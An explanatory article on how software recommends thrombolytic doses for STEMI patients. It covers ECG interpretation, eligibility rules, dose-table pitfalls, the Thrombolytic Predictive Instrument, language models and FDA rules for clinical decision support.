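# Automated thrombolytic dosing recommendations in emergency cardiac care: how they are produced, checked and accounted for

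## Thrombolysis for heart attacks, and where software enters the decision

Thrombolysis is treatment with a drug, called a thrombolytic, that dissolves blood clots. In emergency cardiac care it is mainly used for ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), a heart attack in which the electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the skin) suggests that a clot has fully blocked a coronary artery. A thrombolytic can reopen the artery when the patient is far from any specialist hospital, but it occasionally causes fatal bleeding in the brain.

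In an automated dosing recommendation, software proposes a thrombolytic and a dose for a particular patient, based on the ECG and facts such as age, weight and medical history. The recommendation has no effect until a person orders and gives the drug.

### The blocked artery and the drug that opens it

The coronary arteries supply the heart muscle with blood. The current American guideline, *Guideline for the Management of Patients With Acute Coronary Syndromes* (Rao, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2025), traces most heart attacks to a fatty plaque in the artery wall. Fat and inflammation make the plaque unstable. Its surface ruptures or erodes, and its contents set off clotting when they meet the blood. The clot is a mesh of fibrin, a protein that forms threads, with platelets and red cells caught in it. A clot that only narrows the artery may deprive just the inner layer of the heart wall of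 oxygen. In STEMI, the clot has typically closed the artery, and the whole thickness of the wall goes without oxygen.

Heart muscle cut off from its blood supply begins to die within about half an hour. The damage starts at the inner surface and spreads outwards over several hours, and scar tissue replaces the dead muscle. Robert Byrne, who chaired the task force behind the current European guideline, said in DAIC's *First ESC Guidelines Covering All Acute Coronary Syndromes Published* (2023) that the sooner doctors open the artery, the less muscle the patient loses. Rao and colleagues give figures for patients whose doctors open the artery mechanically. Each 30 minutes of delay raises the relative risk of death within a year by 7.5%. For patients whose heart is already failing to maintain the circulation, one observational analysis found 3 to 4 extra deaths per 100 for every 10 minutes of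 delay beyond the first hour.

A thrombolytic dissolves a clot indirectly, by activating plasminogen, an inactive protein in the blood, some of which binds to the fibrin threads in the clot. The drug cuts plasminogen into an active enzyme, plasmin, which cuts the fibrin into soluble fragments until the clot breaks up. The body makes its own activator, tissue plasminogen activator, and the modern drugs are manufactured versions of it. They act mainly where fibrin is present, which spares some of the clotting proteins elsewhere in the blood. But they act on any fibrin they reach, including a plug sealing a weak vessel in the brain.

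Thrombolysis within six hours of the first symptoms prevents about 30 early deaths per 1,000 patients, compared with no reopening treatment. The benefit shrinks with delay, partly because older clots resist plasmin better. It also depends on the diagnosis. Rao and colleagues advise against thrombolysis when the ECG shows only ST depression, because these patients would risk bleeding without benefiting. They make an exception when the doctor suspects a true posterior STEMI, a blockage affecting the back of the heart, which a standard ECG shows indirectly.

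### PCI and the 120-minute rule

The preferred treatment is percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), in which a cardiologist passes a catheter from the wrist or groin to the blocked artery, opens the artery with a balloon and usually leaves a metal stent in place. When the delay to treatment is similar, PCI does better than thrombolysis on almost every measure that Rao and colleagues list. It opens more arteries, and fewer patients have another heart attack, bleed into the brain or die. But it requires a catheter laboratory and a trained team, available at any hour and close enough for the patient to reach in time.

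The American guideline (Rao and colleagues) sets a goal of 90 minutes from first medical contact to PCI, or 120 minutes if the patient has to move between hospitals. First medical contact is the moment when someone who can record and interpret an ECG reaches the patient. The guideline recommends a thrombolytic if the expected delay to PCI exceeds 120 minutes, symptoms began less than 12 hours ago and the patient has no contraindication (a condition that forbids the drug or makes its risk hard to justify).

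The current European guideline (2023) uses the same 120-minute limit but counts from the ECG diagnosis. The two starting points are about ten minutes apart when the ECG is prompt, and further apart when it is late. Local documents sometimes mix the two. NHS Grampian's *Thrombolysis in Acute ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction (STEMI)* (2023), a protocol for the north-east of Scotland, cites the European guideline but counts from first medical contact. Anyone who programs the rule has to choose a starting point, and that choice determines the treatment for a patient near the limit.

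The limit is partly a convention. No recent trial has measured the delay at which PCI loses its advantage, and a single round number is easier to use in an emergency than a sliding scale. The evidence does support thrombolysis as a reasonable second choice. In the STREAM trial, investigators randomly assigned 1,892 patients to thrombolysis before hospital or transfer for PCI. All had sought care within three hours of their first symptoms and could not have PCI within an hour. Rao and colleagues report that the two groups had similar combined rates of death, shock, heart failure and repeat heart attack at 30 days, and similar death rates at one year.

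The expected delay is harder to get right than the limit. It is the sum of the wait for an ambulance or aircraft, the journey and the time to assemble the team. Rao and colleagues warn that clinicians frequently underestimate transfer delays, and they want an estimate for each patient. As a shortcut, NHS Grampian advises staff to consider thrombolysis for anyone more than 60 minutes' travel from the catheter laboratory, after discussing the patient with a coronary care unit.

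Thrombolysis is mostly for the large proportion of the world's patients who live more than an hour's drive from a hospital that performs PCI. Some of them reach a small rural hospital first, and others are treated by paramedics. *Tenecteplase* (2026), a review in the journal *Heart*, describes treatment by ambulance crews as an important strategy in rural and remote areas. Across six randomised trials with 6,434 patients, thrombolysis before hospital cut early deaths by 17% compared with thrombolysis after arrival. In countries with very few catheter laboratories, there may be no hospital offering PCI to transfer the patient to, which leaves the drug as the only means of opening the artery.

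NHS Grampian asks for the thrombolytic injection within 10 minutes of first medical contact, while Queensland Health's *Reperfusion for STEMI Clinical Pathway* (2026), the form that hospitals in that Australian state use, allows 30. So the decision often falls to a general doctor, nurse or paramedic who has minutes to make it and can reach a cardiologist only by phone. A computed recommendation has the most to offer in this setting, but few people are present to notice a wrong one.

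### Four drugs, four ways of giving them

The thrombolytics differ more in the work of giving them than in how many lives they save. The regimens below show how that work differs, but clinicians take actual doses from the current product label and local protocol.

| Drug | How staff give it for STEMI | What varies with body weight |
|---|---|---|
| Tenecteplase | One bolus (a dose injected all at once) | The size of the bolus, in five weight bands |
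| Alteplase | A 15 mg bolus, then an infusion of up to 50 mg over 30 minutes and up to 35 mg over the next 60 | Both infusion stages, for adults under 67 kg |
| Reteplase | Two boluses of 10 units, 30 minutes apart | Nothing |
| Streptokinase | An infusion, usually over 30 to 60 minutes | Nothing |

Streptokinase, the oldest of the four, comes from bacteria. It can provoke an immune reaction, and it activates plasminogen throughout the bloodstream as well as at the clot. It is no longer sold in the United States, but its low price keeps it in use elsewhere. Rao and colleagues prefer the three fibrin-specific drugs because they open more arteries. Tenecteplase is an engineered form of alteplase that binds more selectively to fibrin. In a large randomised trial, the two drugs had equivalent death rates at 30 days, and tenecteplase caused less bleeding outside the brain. Reteplase has not improved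 survival over alteplase, so its advantage is its fixed dose.

*Tenecteplase* describes the drug as the established choice for STEMI patients who cannot reach PCI quickly. It has practical advantages over alteplase, which needs a pump, a reliable drip and a change of rate at 30 minutes, perhaps in a moving ambulance. Staff giving tenecteplase need the patient's weight and a syringe, and NHS Grampian instructs them to inject it over 5 to 10 seconds.

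The speed of a tenecteplase injection is also its drawback. Suppose that ten minutes into treatment the patient develops a sudden severe headache, or a relative mentions that the patient had a brain haemorrhage two years ago. An 80 kg patient on alteplase has by then received about 32 mg of a planned 100 mg. Staff can stop the pump, and the blood level falls by half in about five minutes. With reteplase, they can withhold the second bolus. With tenecteplase, the whole dose is already in the blood, where its level takes roughly 20 minutes to halve, so a check can protect the patient only if it is done before the injection.

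### Bleeding, and the hours after the dose

The most feared complication is intracranial haemorrhage, bleeding inside the skull. It occurs in about 1 in 100 patients who receive a full dose of a modern thrombolytic for STEMI, and it is often fatal. In STREAM the rate was 1.0% with thrombolysis and 0.2% with PCI. After the investigators halved the tenecteplase dose for patients over 75, the rates were 0.5% and 0.3%, but so few patients bled that the fall could be due to chance. The risk varies widely between patients and rises with age, low body weight, high blood pressure and previous stroke. These are among the details a dosing program needs, but staff may know them only roughly. Patients also receive aspirin, a second antiplatelet drug and usually a heparin to stop the clot re-forming, and each of these increases the risk of bleeding.

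Staff watch for failed treatment and bleeding at the same time. Queensland Health assigns one nurse to the patient for the first hour, with continuous heart monitoring and repeated neurological checks, and calls for new ECGs at 30, 60 and 90 minutes. If the artery has opened, the pain usually eases and the raised ST segment on the ECG falls. If pain persists and the elevation has not fallen by more than half at 60 minutes, the form tells staff to call an interventional cardiologist urgently. Rao and colleagues use the same 50% threshold for heart attacks affecting the front wall of the heart, but 70% for those affecting the lower wall.

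When thrombolysis fails to open the blocked artery, the next step is rescue PCI, an emergency catheter procedure to open it. Investigators in the REACT trial assigned 427 patients whose thrombolysis had failed at 90 minutes to rescue PCI, a second round of thrombolysis or conservative care. Over six months, the rescue PCI group had the fewest deaths, repeat heart attacks, strokes and cases of severe heart failure. Rescue PCI also caused more bleeding in trials of that period, when cardiologists usually inserted the catheter through the groin. Rao and colleagues judge that the benefits outweigh the risks for most patients now that the wrist is the usual route.

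A patient who responds well still needs the catheter laboratory, because the damaged plaque remains and the artery can close again. The American guideline therefore calls for immediate transfer to a PCI hospital for everyone who receives a thrombolytic, and an X-ray examination of the arteries 2 to 24 hours later, with PCI if necessary. In a pooled comparison, thrombolysis followed by planned PCI lowered the death rate by 21% relative to thrombolysis alone.

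Staff suspect intracranial haemorrhage if a patient develops a new headache, vomiting, drowsiness or weakness on one side. They stop the anticoagulant and any thrombolytic still running, arrange an urgent brain scan and call the neurosurgeons. They may also reverse heparin, replace the fibrinogen that plasmin has broken down and give a drug that blocks plasmin. These measures can limit bleeding that has already begun.

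### From signal to injection

There are seven steps between attaching the electrodes and injecting the drug. Software already plays some part in most of them, but how much varies greatly between a city hospital with electronic prescribing and an ambulance with a laminated card.

| Step | Where software acts today | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The ECG machine records, filters and can transmit the tracing | Place the electrodes and judge the quality of the tracing |
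| Diagnosis | Many machines print an automatic interpretation | Read the tracing, set it against the symptoms and decide whether this is STEMI |
| Eligibility | A program can prompt questions or search the medical record | Question the patient, estimate the delay to PCI and weigh the contraindications |
| Dose | A calculator or electronic protocol can look up the amount | Weigh the patient or estimate the weight, and accept or change the result |
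| Order | Electronic prescribing carries the order and can raise alerts | Authorise the treatment |
| Preparation | In some hospitals a scanner matches the vial to the order | Dissolve the powder and draw up the volume |
| Injection | None | Confirm the patient and push the plunger |

None of this strictly needs a computer. Queensland Health's two-page paper form covers the same steps, including the ECG criteria, contraindications, weight and milligrams given, and everyone who writes on it signs it. Staff look up the dose in a five-row table and reduce it for older patients, which even a tired paramedic can do easily with the table in hand.

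The difficult judgements, reading the ECG and establishing the patient's history, come before the dose calculation, and a correct calculation does not fix an error made there. If a program mistakes a harmless ECG variant for STEMI, or uses a guessed weight, it will still return a precise-looking dose. The later steps offer a last chance to catch the mistake if someone rechecks the ECG and the patient. In a remote ambulance, the person who accepts the recommendation may also dissolve the powder and inject the drug a minute or two later.

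## How software turns monitored data into a drug and a dose

A program that recommends a thrombolytic dose collects an ECG and some facts about the patient, tests them against rules, and looks up the dose in a table. Each stage uses the previous stage's output and can rarely check it.

| Stage | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire the ECG | Voltages from ten electrodes | Twelve digital traces, called leads | Swapped electrodes or movement distort the traces |
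| Interpret the ECG | The twelve leads | A diagnosis, or a probability of one | A harmless variant counts as STEMI, or a real blockage does not |
| Collect patient data | Monitor readings, the medical record, typed answers | Age, weight, blood pressure, medicines, history, time of onset | A value is missing, out of date or in the wrong unit |
| Apply eligibility rules | The diagnosis and the patient data | Eligible, not eligible, or more information needed | An unanswered question counts as "no" |
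| Estimate the time to PCI | Location, transport, readiness of the catheter laboratory | A number of minutes | The estimate covers only the drive |
| Look up the dose | Drug, protocol, weight, age | An amount in milligrams or units | The program uses the wrong table or a default weight |
| Display the result | The amount and the data behind it | A message on a screen or printout | The number appears without the weight or protocol that produced it |

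Different products usually cover different stages. For example, an ECG machine may print a diagnosis, a nurse may type the patient's weight into the hospital record, and a doctor then reads both before opening an order form.

### From electrodes to a diagnosis

Staff attach ten electrodes to the chest and limbs, and the ECG machine combines their voltages into twelve leads, each showing the heart's electrical activity from a different angle. It filters out interference from muscles and mains electricity, then stores the voltage several hundred times a second. If someone swaps the two arm electrodes, the machine still produces twelve clean-looking traces, but some are upside down or labelled as the wrong lead.

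The older way to interpret the traces is to measure them. A program finds each heartbeat, averages several beats to reduce noise and locates the J point, where the main spike of the beat ends and the ST segment begins. It then compares the height of the ST segment with the flat baseline between beats. *Thrombolysis predictive instrument*, a United States patent (Selker, Wagner and colleagues, 1991), gives a typical pair of rules. The program reports a heart attack of the front wall if two of the six chest leads show ST elevation above 0.2 millivolts, or a Q wave (an initial downward deflection) lasting at least 0.03 seconds. For the lower wall, it checks three other leads, and the threshold for ST elevation is only 0.1 millivolts, or one millimetre on standard ECG paper.

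Anyone can check such a rule by measuring the printout with a ruler. Its weakness is that ST elevation can have causes other than a blocked artery, such as inflammation of the sac around the heart, an old scar, or a normal variant in a healthy young man.

A neural network takes the recorded voltages themselves as input, often tens of thousands of numbers for a ten-second recording. It combines them through many layers of multiplication and addition into a single number between 0 and 1, which its developers treat as the probability of STEMI. The developers train the network on thousands of recordings, labelled by cardiologists or from X-ray examination of the arteries. A training program repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the labels and slightly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. The developers then choose the probability at which the system raises an alarm.

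Such a network can use patterns that nobody has written down as a rule. But a doctor can't tell from its weights why it raised an alarm, it can reproduce mistakes in its training labels, and it may be less accurate on patients or machines unlike those in the training data. Its output is also only a diagnosis. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence assisted electrocardiogram interpretation improves door to balloon time* summarises a randomised trial of 43,234 patients in which Lin and colleagues used an AI reading of the ECG to pick out patients for urgent PCI. Treatment started sooner, but doctors still chose the treatment.

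### What the monitor does not measure

A bedside monitor records heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen saturation, but not the patient's weight, age or medicines, or when the pain began. Software has to get these from the medical record or from someone typing them in.

Monitor data is least complete for contraindications. Houston Methodist's *Tenecteplase for Myocardial Infarction* (2023), the electronic order form of a hospital group in Texas, lists seven absolute and nine relative ones. A monitor can directly measure only one of the sixteen, very high blood pressure on arrival. The others depend on history, examination or earlier scans, so even a perfect monitor feed would give a program almost no information about whether the drug is safe for a particular patient.

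A medical record fills some of the gaps, but it can be out of date or incomplete. The weight may come from a clinic visit two years ago. The medicines list may include an anticoagulant that the patient has stopped, or omit one that another hospital started last week. An empty box beside "previous brain haemorrhage" can mean that the patient never had one or that nobody asked. A well-designed program therefore records each answer as "yes", "no" or "unknown", and does not treat "unknown" as "no".

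Wrong units are harder to catch than missing values. A 70 kg man weighs about 154 pounds. If a nurse types 154 into a field meant for kilograms, Houston Methodist's weight table gives 50 mg of tenecteplase instead of the correct 40 mg. A check for impossible values may not help, because some patients weigh 154 kg. Showing the entry in both units, or comparing it with an earlier weight, gives staff a better chance of noticing the error.

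### Eligibility and the time to PCI

The eligibility stage combines the facts using logical conditions. In the simplest form, the program checks for STEMI and any absolute contraindication, and applies the guideline's 12-hour and 120-minute limits. If a fact needed for one of these checks is missing, the program should request it.

Simple conditions handle exceptions poorly. *Review of Current Management of Myocardial Infarction* notes that PCI may still be appropriate after 12 hours if the heart muscle remains short of blood or the heart can no longer maintain the circulation. A program that applied one 12-hour cut-off to both thrombolysis and PCI would wrongly report that such a patient was too late for either. Relative contraindications are even harder to express as simple conditions, because a doctor has to weigh them against the size of the heart attack and the length of the delay. A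 fixed rule can block the drug, ignore the contraindication or, most usefully, flag it for the doctor.

The time to PCI includes more than the drive. If the drive takes 70 minutes, the ambulance needs 25 minutes to arrive and the hospital needs another 30 to assemble its team and reach the artery, the total is 125 minutes, which favours the drug. A program that counted only the drive would recommend transfer for PCI. Live traffic data would make the 70-minute estimate more accurate but would not account for the other 55 minutes. When the total is near the limit for choosing PCI, a range such as "105 to 140 minutes" shows the uncertainty better than a single number, but it leaves the doctor with the decision that the program was supposed to simplify.

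### Looking up the dose

Once someone has chosen the drug and the protocol, the dose of tenecteplase is a table lookup. A safe version might run as follows:

```
function tenecteplase_dose(patient, protocol):
    if protocol.indication is not "STEMI":
        return "cannot compute: wrong protocol"
    if patient.weight or patient.age is missing:
        return "cannot compute: enter weight and age"
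    if patient.weight is outside plausible limits:
        return "cannot compute: check weight and unit"
```

    row  = row of protocol.table where
           row.lower <= patient.weight < row.upper
    dose = row.dose

    if protocol.reduces_dose_for_age
       and patient.age >= protocol.reduction_age:
        dose = dose * protocol.reduction_factor

    return dose, patient.weight, source of weight,
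           patient.age, protocol.name, protocol.version
```

Most of the code handles cases where it should not recommend a dose. The last line returns the dose with the data used to choose it, so that a reader can see a wrong weight or protocol without having to infer it from the milligrams.

A programmer might write a tidier-looking but unsafe version, a chain of tests that returns 30 mg if the weight is below 60 kg, 35 mg if it is below 70 kg, and so on up the bands, with 50 mg for everyone left over. This works when a weight has been entered, but if the field is empty, the result depends on the programming language. In some languages, comparing a missing value with a number always gives "false", so every test fails and the chain returns 50 mg. In others, an empty value counts as zero, so the chain returns 30 mg.

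Both answers look like ordinary doses. A woman of 55 kg would receive 50 mg, two-thirds more than the 30 mg listed for her weight, when her low weight raises her risk of bleeding into the brain. A man of 95 kg might receive 30 mg instead of the 50 mg listed for his weight, and his artery might stay closed. A programmer can create the same hazard by filling empty fields with an "average" weight so that the screen never shows an error.

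A program that won't calculate a dose without a measured weight can also cause problems. A remote ambulance may have no scale, and a crew that keeps seeing "cannot compute" will type a guess to get past it. It is better for the program to accept a weight entered as an estimate and print "estimated" beside the dose. The 10 kg weight bands absorb some of the error. If a patient weighs 81 kg, a guess of 84 kg doesn't change the dose, but a guess of 78 kg moves the patient down a band and lowers the dose by 5 mg.

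The weight bands need exact boundaries. Houston Methodist writes "60 to < 70 kg", which leaves no gap before the next row. Allina Health's *Level 1 STEMI* (2022), a protocol from Minnesota, uses "60 kg to 69.99 kg" and starts the next row at 70. This gap wouldn't confuse a person, but a program that converts pounds to kilograms can produce a weight such as 69.995 kg, which matches neither row.

Choosing the wrong table does more damage than misreading the right one. Allina's table gives half doses, so an 85 kg patient gets 22.5 mg from it and 45 mg from Houston Methodist's. Doctors also use tenecteplase for strokes caused by a clot, according to the narrative review *Tenecteplase—What Have We Learned till Now?*. The stroke dose is 0.25 mg per kilogram, up to 25 mg, which is about 21 mg for the same patient. A dose in the low twenties could therefore be either a deliberate half dose for a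 heart attack or a stroke dose that someone selected by mistake.

### What a "fixed bolus" on the screen can mean

A display that reads "fixed bolus" may describe a regimen that is the same for everyone. Reteplase is the standard example, and *Retavase Dosage* (2024) specifies the same two injections for every patient. However, few doctors in Britain or the United States will see it on a screen. Unbound Medicine's *reteplase* entry lists the drug as no longer available in the United States, and Hospital Pharmacy Europe reports that its manufacturer discontinued it in the United Kingdom.

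In Russia, doctors can give heart attack patients a single 15 mg bolus of non-immunogenic staphylokinase whatever their weight, as *The Safety of Non‐immunogenic Recombinant Staphylokinase in Elderly Patients* describes. A Chinese trial listed by the register MedPath also used a flat dose, a 16 mg bolus of a locally made form of tenecteplase, and excluded anyone under 50 kg. A program that identifies the drug only as "tenecteplase" could therefore apply a Western weight table to a product that investigators tested at a much smaller dose.

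More often, the dose on the screen comes from one row of a weight table. "Tenecteplase 45 mg, single bolus" is the row for patients between 80 and 90 kg. "Single bolus" means that staff inject the whole dose at once and do not adjust it afterwards. Someone who reads "single" as "standard" may give the next patient the same amount regardless of weight.

A local default can also produce a fixed amount. A hospital might preselect one row of its order form to save time, or load a half-dose table as its usual protocol. The choice may be deliberate and well argued, but the doctor who sees the result may not know that the hospital made one.

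The remaining possibility is an error, such as the 50 mg from an empty weight field. A shortened display can also cause an error. If a small screen shows only the first line of the alteplase regimen, "alteplase 15 mg bolus", the bolus dose is correct but both infusions are missing, and these can total 85 mg.

### Order forms with a choice of rows

The simplest working design is an order set, an electronic form that groups the drugs, tests and nursing instructions for one condition and leaves the last step of the dose lookup to the doctor. Houston Methodist's form lists five weight bands with a dose beside each, preselects none of them, and requires the doctor to pick one. It also asks the doctor to attest that the patient has a STEMI and that either a delay to PCI is likely or the situation warrants emergency thrombolysis.

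The same form preselects many other items, including blood tests, a repeat ECG, bleeding precautions and a request for a pharmacist to manage heparin. The designers evidently wanted routine orders to be automatic and the irreversible choice to require a deliberate click. The sixteen contraindications appear as plain text at the top. Nothing on the printed form suggests that the computer checks them against the patient's record, so a doctor can scroll past them.

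An order set is predictable, and a pharmacist can check every possible output in a few minutes. But it treats all patients who pass its rules alike and does not estimate how much a particular patient would benefit.

### Predicting the outcome: the Thrombolytic Predictive Instrument

In the 1990s, a group led by the Boston physician Harry Selker built software for that purpose. Their Thrombolytic Predictive Instrument ran inside an ECG machine and estimated what would probably happen to a patient with and without the drug. The method goes back to the 1991 patent, which describes a processor that takes measurements from the ECG and asks the user for the rest through a keypad. For the risk of death, the processor uses a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of patient characteristics into a probability:

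```
ln(P / (1 − P)) = b0 + b1·X1 + … + bp·Xp
                  + T·(c0·Y0 + c1·Y1 + … + cm·Ym)
```

P is the probability of death. The X terms are characteristics such as age and blood pressure, and the Y terms allow the effect of treatment to differ between patients. T is 0 without the drug and 1 with it. The processor runs the formula twice for each patient, once with each value of T, and reports both probabilities and their ratio. Selker and colleagues wanted doctors to see the probabilities as well as the ratio, because halving a risk of 20% saves far more lives than halving a risk of 1%.

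The patent's example took its coefficients from published summaries of an Italian trial. For the finished instrument, Selker, Griffith and colleagues (1997), in *Patient-specific predictions of outcomes in myocardial infarction for real-time emergency use*, assembled individual data on 4,911 patients from 13 trials and registries. All had ST elevation, and 3,483 had received a thrombolytic. The researchers built separate models for five outcomes:

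| Outcome | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 7.1% |
| Death within one year | 10.9% |
| Cardiac arrest | 3.7% |
| Intracranial haemorrhage due to the drug | 0.6% |
| Other major bleeding due to the drug | 5.0% |

For the deaths and cardiac arrest, the instrument gives one probability with treatment and one without.

McGinn's *Benefit from thrombolysis in acute MI was predicted in the emergency department* lists the weights in the 30-day model as odds ratios. Each extra ten years of age multiplies the odds of death by 1.75, and diabetes multiplies them by 2.52. A faster heart rate also raises the odds, while thrombolysis multiplies them by 0.30. A patient with a 10% risk of death without the drug has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 0.30 gives odds of 0.033, or a risk of about 3%.

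By that calculation, treatment would prevent almost 70 deaths per 1,000 such patients, more than twice the average of about 30 per 1,000 for treatment within six hours. The gap may be partly due to how early these patients arrived and how ill they were. The database's registries may also contribute, because doctors chose whom to treat and may have withheld the drug from the frailest patients. A model trained on such records can overestimate the drug's benefit if the treated patients were already more likely to survive.

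The researchers measured how well each model separated patients who had the outcome from those who did not. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The five models scored between 0.77 and 0.84. For the two models that predict death, the researchers set aside a third of the patients as a test group, and both models scored 0.76 on them. Models with these scores separate patients well enough to be useful, but many individual predictions will still be wrong.

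The haemorrhage model rests on much less evidence, although haemorrhage was the complication doctors most needed guidance on. An average risk of 0.6% implies only about 20 haemorrhages among the 3,483 treated patients, and McGinn describes a separate test group only for the death models.

The database also had no patients over 75, and its median age was 58. According to a summary by Medical Algorithms, the 30-day formula treats everyone aged 75 or over as 75, so a 90-year-old's result is calculated as if the patient were 75. Hewlett-Packard, which sold the instrument, restricted its use to patients aged 35 to 75. Its regulatory summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Model M1792A Thrombolytic Predictive Instrument* (1998), also excludes patients who have contraindications to thrombolytics or conditions that mimic a heart attack. The user had to identify these patients because the calculations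 did not cover either situation.

The machine printed the results at the top of the ECG report, with the data the user had typed in. The American College of Cardiology's *Use of the Electrocardiograph-Based Thrombolytic Predictive Instrument* (2010), a summary of the randomised trial that later tested the printout, lists age, sex, blood pressure, time since onset, and history of hypertension or diabetes among the inputs. A doctor who saw "diabetes: no" on a diabetic patient's report could spot the mistake before relying on the risks. John Eisenberg, head of the federal agency that funded the work, said in AHCPR's *Media Advisory* (1997) that doctors already based these decisions mostly on the same kinds of information. He expected the instrument to make the process more systematic and precise.

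The instrument did not name a drug or a dose, but a related model could help doctors choose the drug. It used data from *GUSTO-I*, a large trial that compared alteplase with streptokinase. Mortality at 30 days was 6.3% with alteplase and 7.3% or 7.4% with streptokinase, depending on how staff gave the heparin. *Selection of thrombolytic therapy for individual patients* (1997) used these data to predict the difference for each patient and turned the result into a nomogram, a chart that doctors can read without a computer. The dose still came from the drug's own regimen.

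### Phone apps for the whole pathway

More recent products focus on sharing information and transferring patients. *Smartphone App for Prehospital ECG Transmission in ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction Activation* describes SMART AMI-ACS, a phone app from Ontario that lets ambulance and hospital staff talk to each other and share ECG images. The app also contains risk calculators and information on diagnosis and treatment. Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, expanded its STEMIcathAID app in 2025 to alert catheter teams and coordinate transfers, replacing a sequence of phone calls and messages. In Shanghai, Chen, Wang and colleagues plan to study an app that links ambulance crews with the receiving hospital (*Impact of a Prehospital Chest Pain Alert App–Mediated Prehospital–in-Hospital Coordination Model*).

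These apps could correct the estimate of the time to PCI, because the people who know the ambulance's position and the laboratory's readiness use the same system. An app that Chinese investigators are testing in the EARLY-OPEN trial goes further and guides early thrombolysis. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Early Thrombolysis Guided by AI-Assisted App in Patients With STEMI (EARLY-OPEN)* lists patient screening, training, route planning, time management and quality control among the app's functions, but not dose calculation.

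### Language models

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what should come next, using patterns from a very large body of writing. It is attractive in an emergency because it can read text that a fixed program cannot, such as a referral letter or a paramedic's free-text notes. Developers often add a search step that finds relevant guideline passages and includes them with the question, so that the answer draws on a current document.

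*Clean & Clear* (2025) describes a prototype chatbot that answers clinicians' questions about guidelines. One of its test questions asks for an intravenous dose of glyceryl trinitrate, a drug that widens blood vessels, for a patient with dangerously high blood pressure. Staff can adjust that infusion as the pressure changes, so they can often correct an imperfect first dose. An error would be riskier with tenecteplase, which is given as a single bolus.

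A larger Chinese project focuses on heart attacks. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Acute Myocardial Infarction Clinical Intelligent Decision Support System (AMI-CIDSS)* registers an observational study of about 15,000 patients at Capital Medical University in Beijing. The investigators plan small models that can run in poorly equipped clinics, and a training method that lets hospitals contribute without pooling their records. The obstacles they list include incompatible data systems, weak local hardware and models that are hard to interpret. The entry does not describe a dose recommendation.

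Published tests provide little evidence about dosing. *Large Language Models in Cardiology*, a systematic review, includes a study of first-aid advice for heart attacks from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The advice was wrong in 5 of 20 responses for users in the Gambia and the United States, and in 9 of 20 for users in India. That chatbot is several generations old, so its error rate is a poor guide to current models. Geneş and Çelik (2024), in *Assessment of ChatGPT's Compliance with ESC-Acute Coronary Syndrome Management Guidelines*, gave ChatGPT 100 true-or-false and multiple-choice questions based on the European guideline and repeated them after 30 days to check consistency. *CardioBench* (2026) is closer to practice because it builds its test cases from real-world cardiovascular data.

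A multiple-choice test cannot show what a model does when the weight is missing, or whether it mixes up the stroke and heart attack regimens in long notes. Repeating the question also matters, because a language model can give different answers to the same input, while a table lookup always returns the same one. A sensible design would have the language model find the weight, medicines and history in the notes, a person confirm them, and a short function like the one above calculate the dose. This would prevent the model from making up a dose, though it could still extract the wrong weight.

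No known product or prototype from 2025 or 2026 computes a thrombolytic dose from a heart attack patient's own data. Some may exist, since hospitals rarely publish the calculators and order forms they build for themselves. The closest documented example in routine use is an order set like Houston Methodist's, where the doctor chooses the weight band and the computer fills in the dose in milligrams.

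## Establishing whether the software is a regulated medical device

Before a company sells a new medical device in the United States, it often has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is safe and effective. Software can count as a medical device, and if a dosing program does, the FDA can demand evidence about its errors and how clinicians use it. Otherwise, a hospital can start using the program without any outside review.

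Whether software is a regulated medical device depends on what the developer intends each function to do, so one product can contain both regulated and unregulated functions. An app might combine a guideline viewer that FDA does not regulate with an ECG reader that it does.

### The four criteria in American law

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts it from regulation as a medical device if it meets all four criteria below. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The guidance is not legally binding, but it shows which products FDA expects to regulate. FDA still listed this version on its website in September 2026.

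| Criterion | What the software must do | How FDA's reading applies to heart attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from a measuring system | An ECG waveform is a pattern |
| 2 | Display, analyse or print medical information | A single blood pressure or a clinician's written ECG finding qualifies |
| 3 | Support or provide recommendations to a health professional | A list of treatments qualifies, but a directive to give one specific treatment does not |
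| 4 | Let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, without relying mainly on it | The user needs an explanation and enough time to consider it |

Criteria 1 and 2 concern the inputs, and the boundary between a measurement and a pattern is gradual. Five successive intervals between heartbeats form a pattern, as do hourly readings of heart rate and oxygen saturation, but vital signs taken at separate visits generally do not. A program can therefore accept a single blood pressure typed in by a nurse and still meet criterion 1, but it would fail if it took a continuous feed from a bedside monitor.

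For criterion 4, FDA wants developers to name the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and show the user any missing or unexpected values. A dose function that returns the patient's weight, the source of that weight and the protocol version along with the dose would partly meet these expectations. But FDA does not consider software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to meet criterion 4, even if it explains its output. FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion, which it expects to increase when people have to act quickly.

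### Three designs for a tenecteplase dose

None of FDA's examples is a thrombolytic dose calculator, so the results below are inferences from the closest ones.

| Design | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that reads the ECG waveform and proposes a dose | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Regulated device |
| Program that takes typed findings and returns one dose | Meets | Meets | Fails | Fails | Regulated device |
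| Order set from which the clinician picks a weight band | Meets | Meets | Meets | Uncertain | Uncertain |

The ECG-reading program is the easiest to classify. Using a tracing from an FDA-cleared ECG machine would not exempt it. In example 19 of the guidance, software analyses such a tracing to detect an abnormal rhythm, and FDA classes that software as a device.

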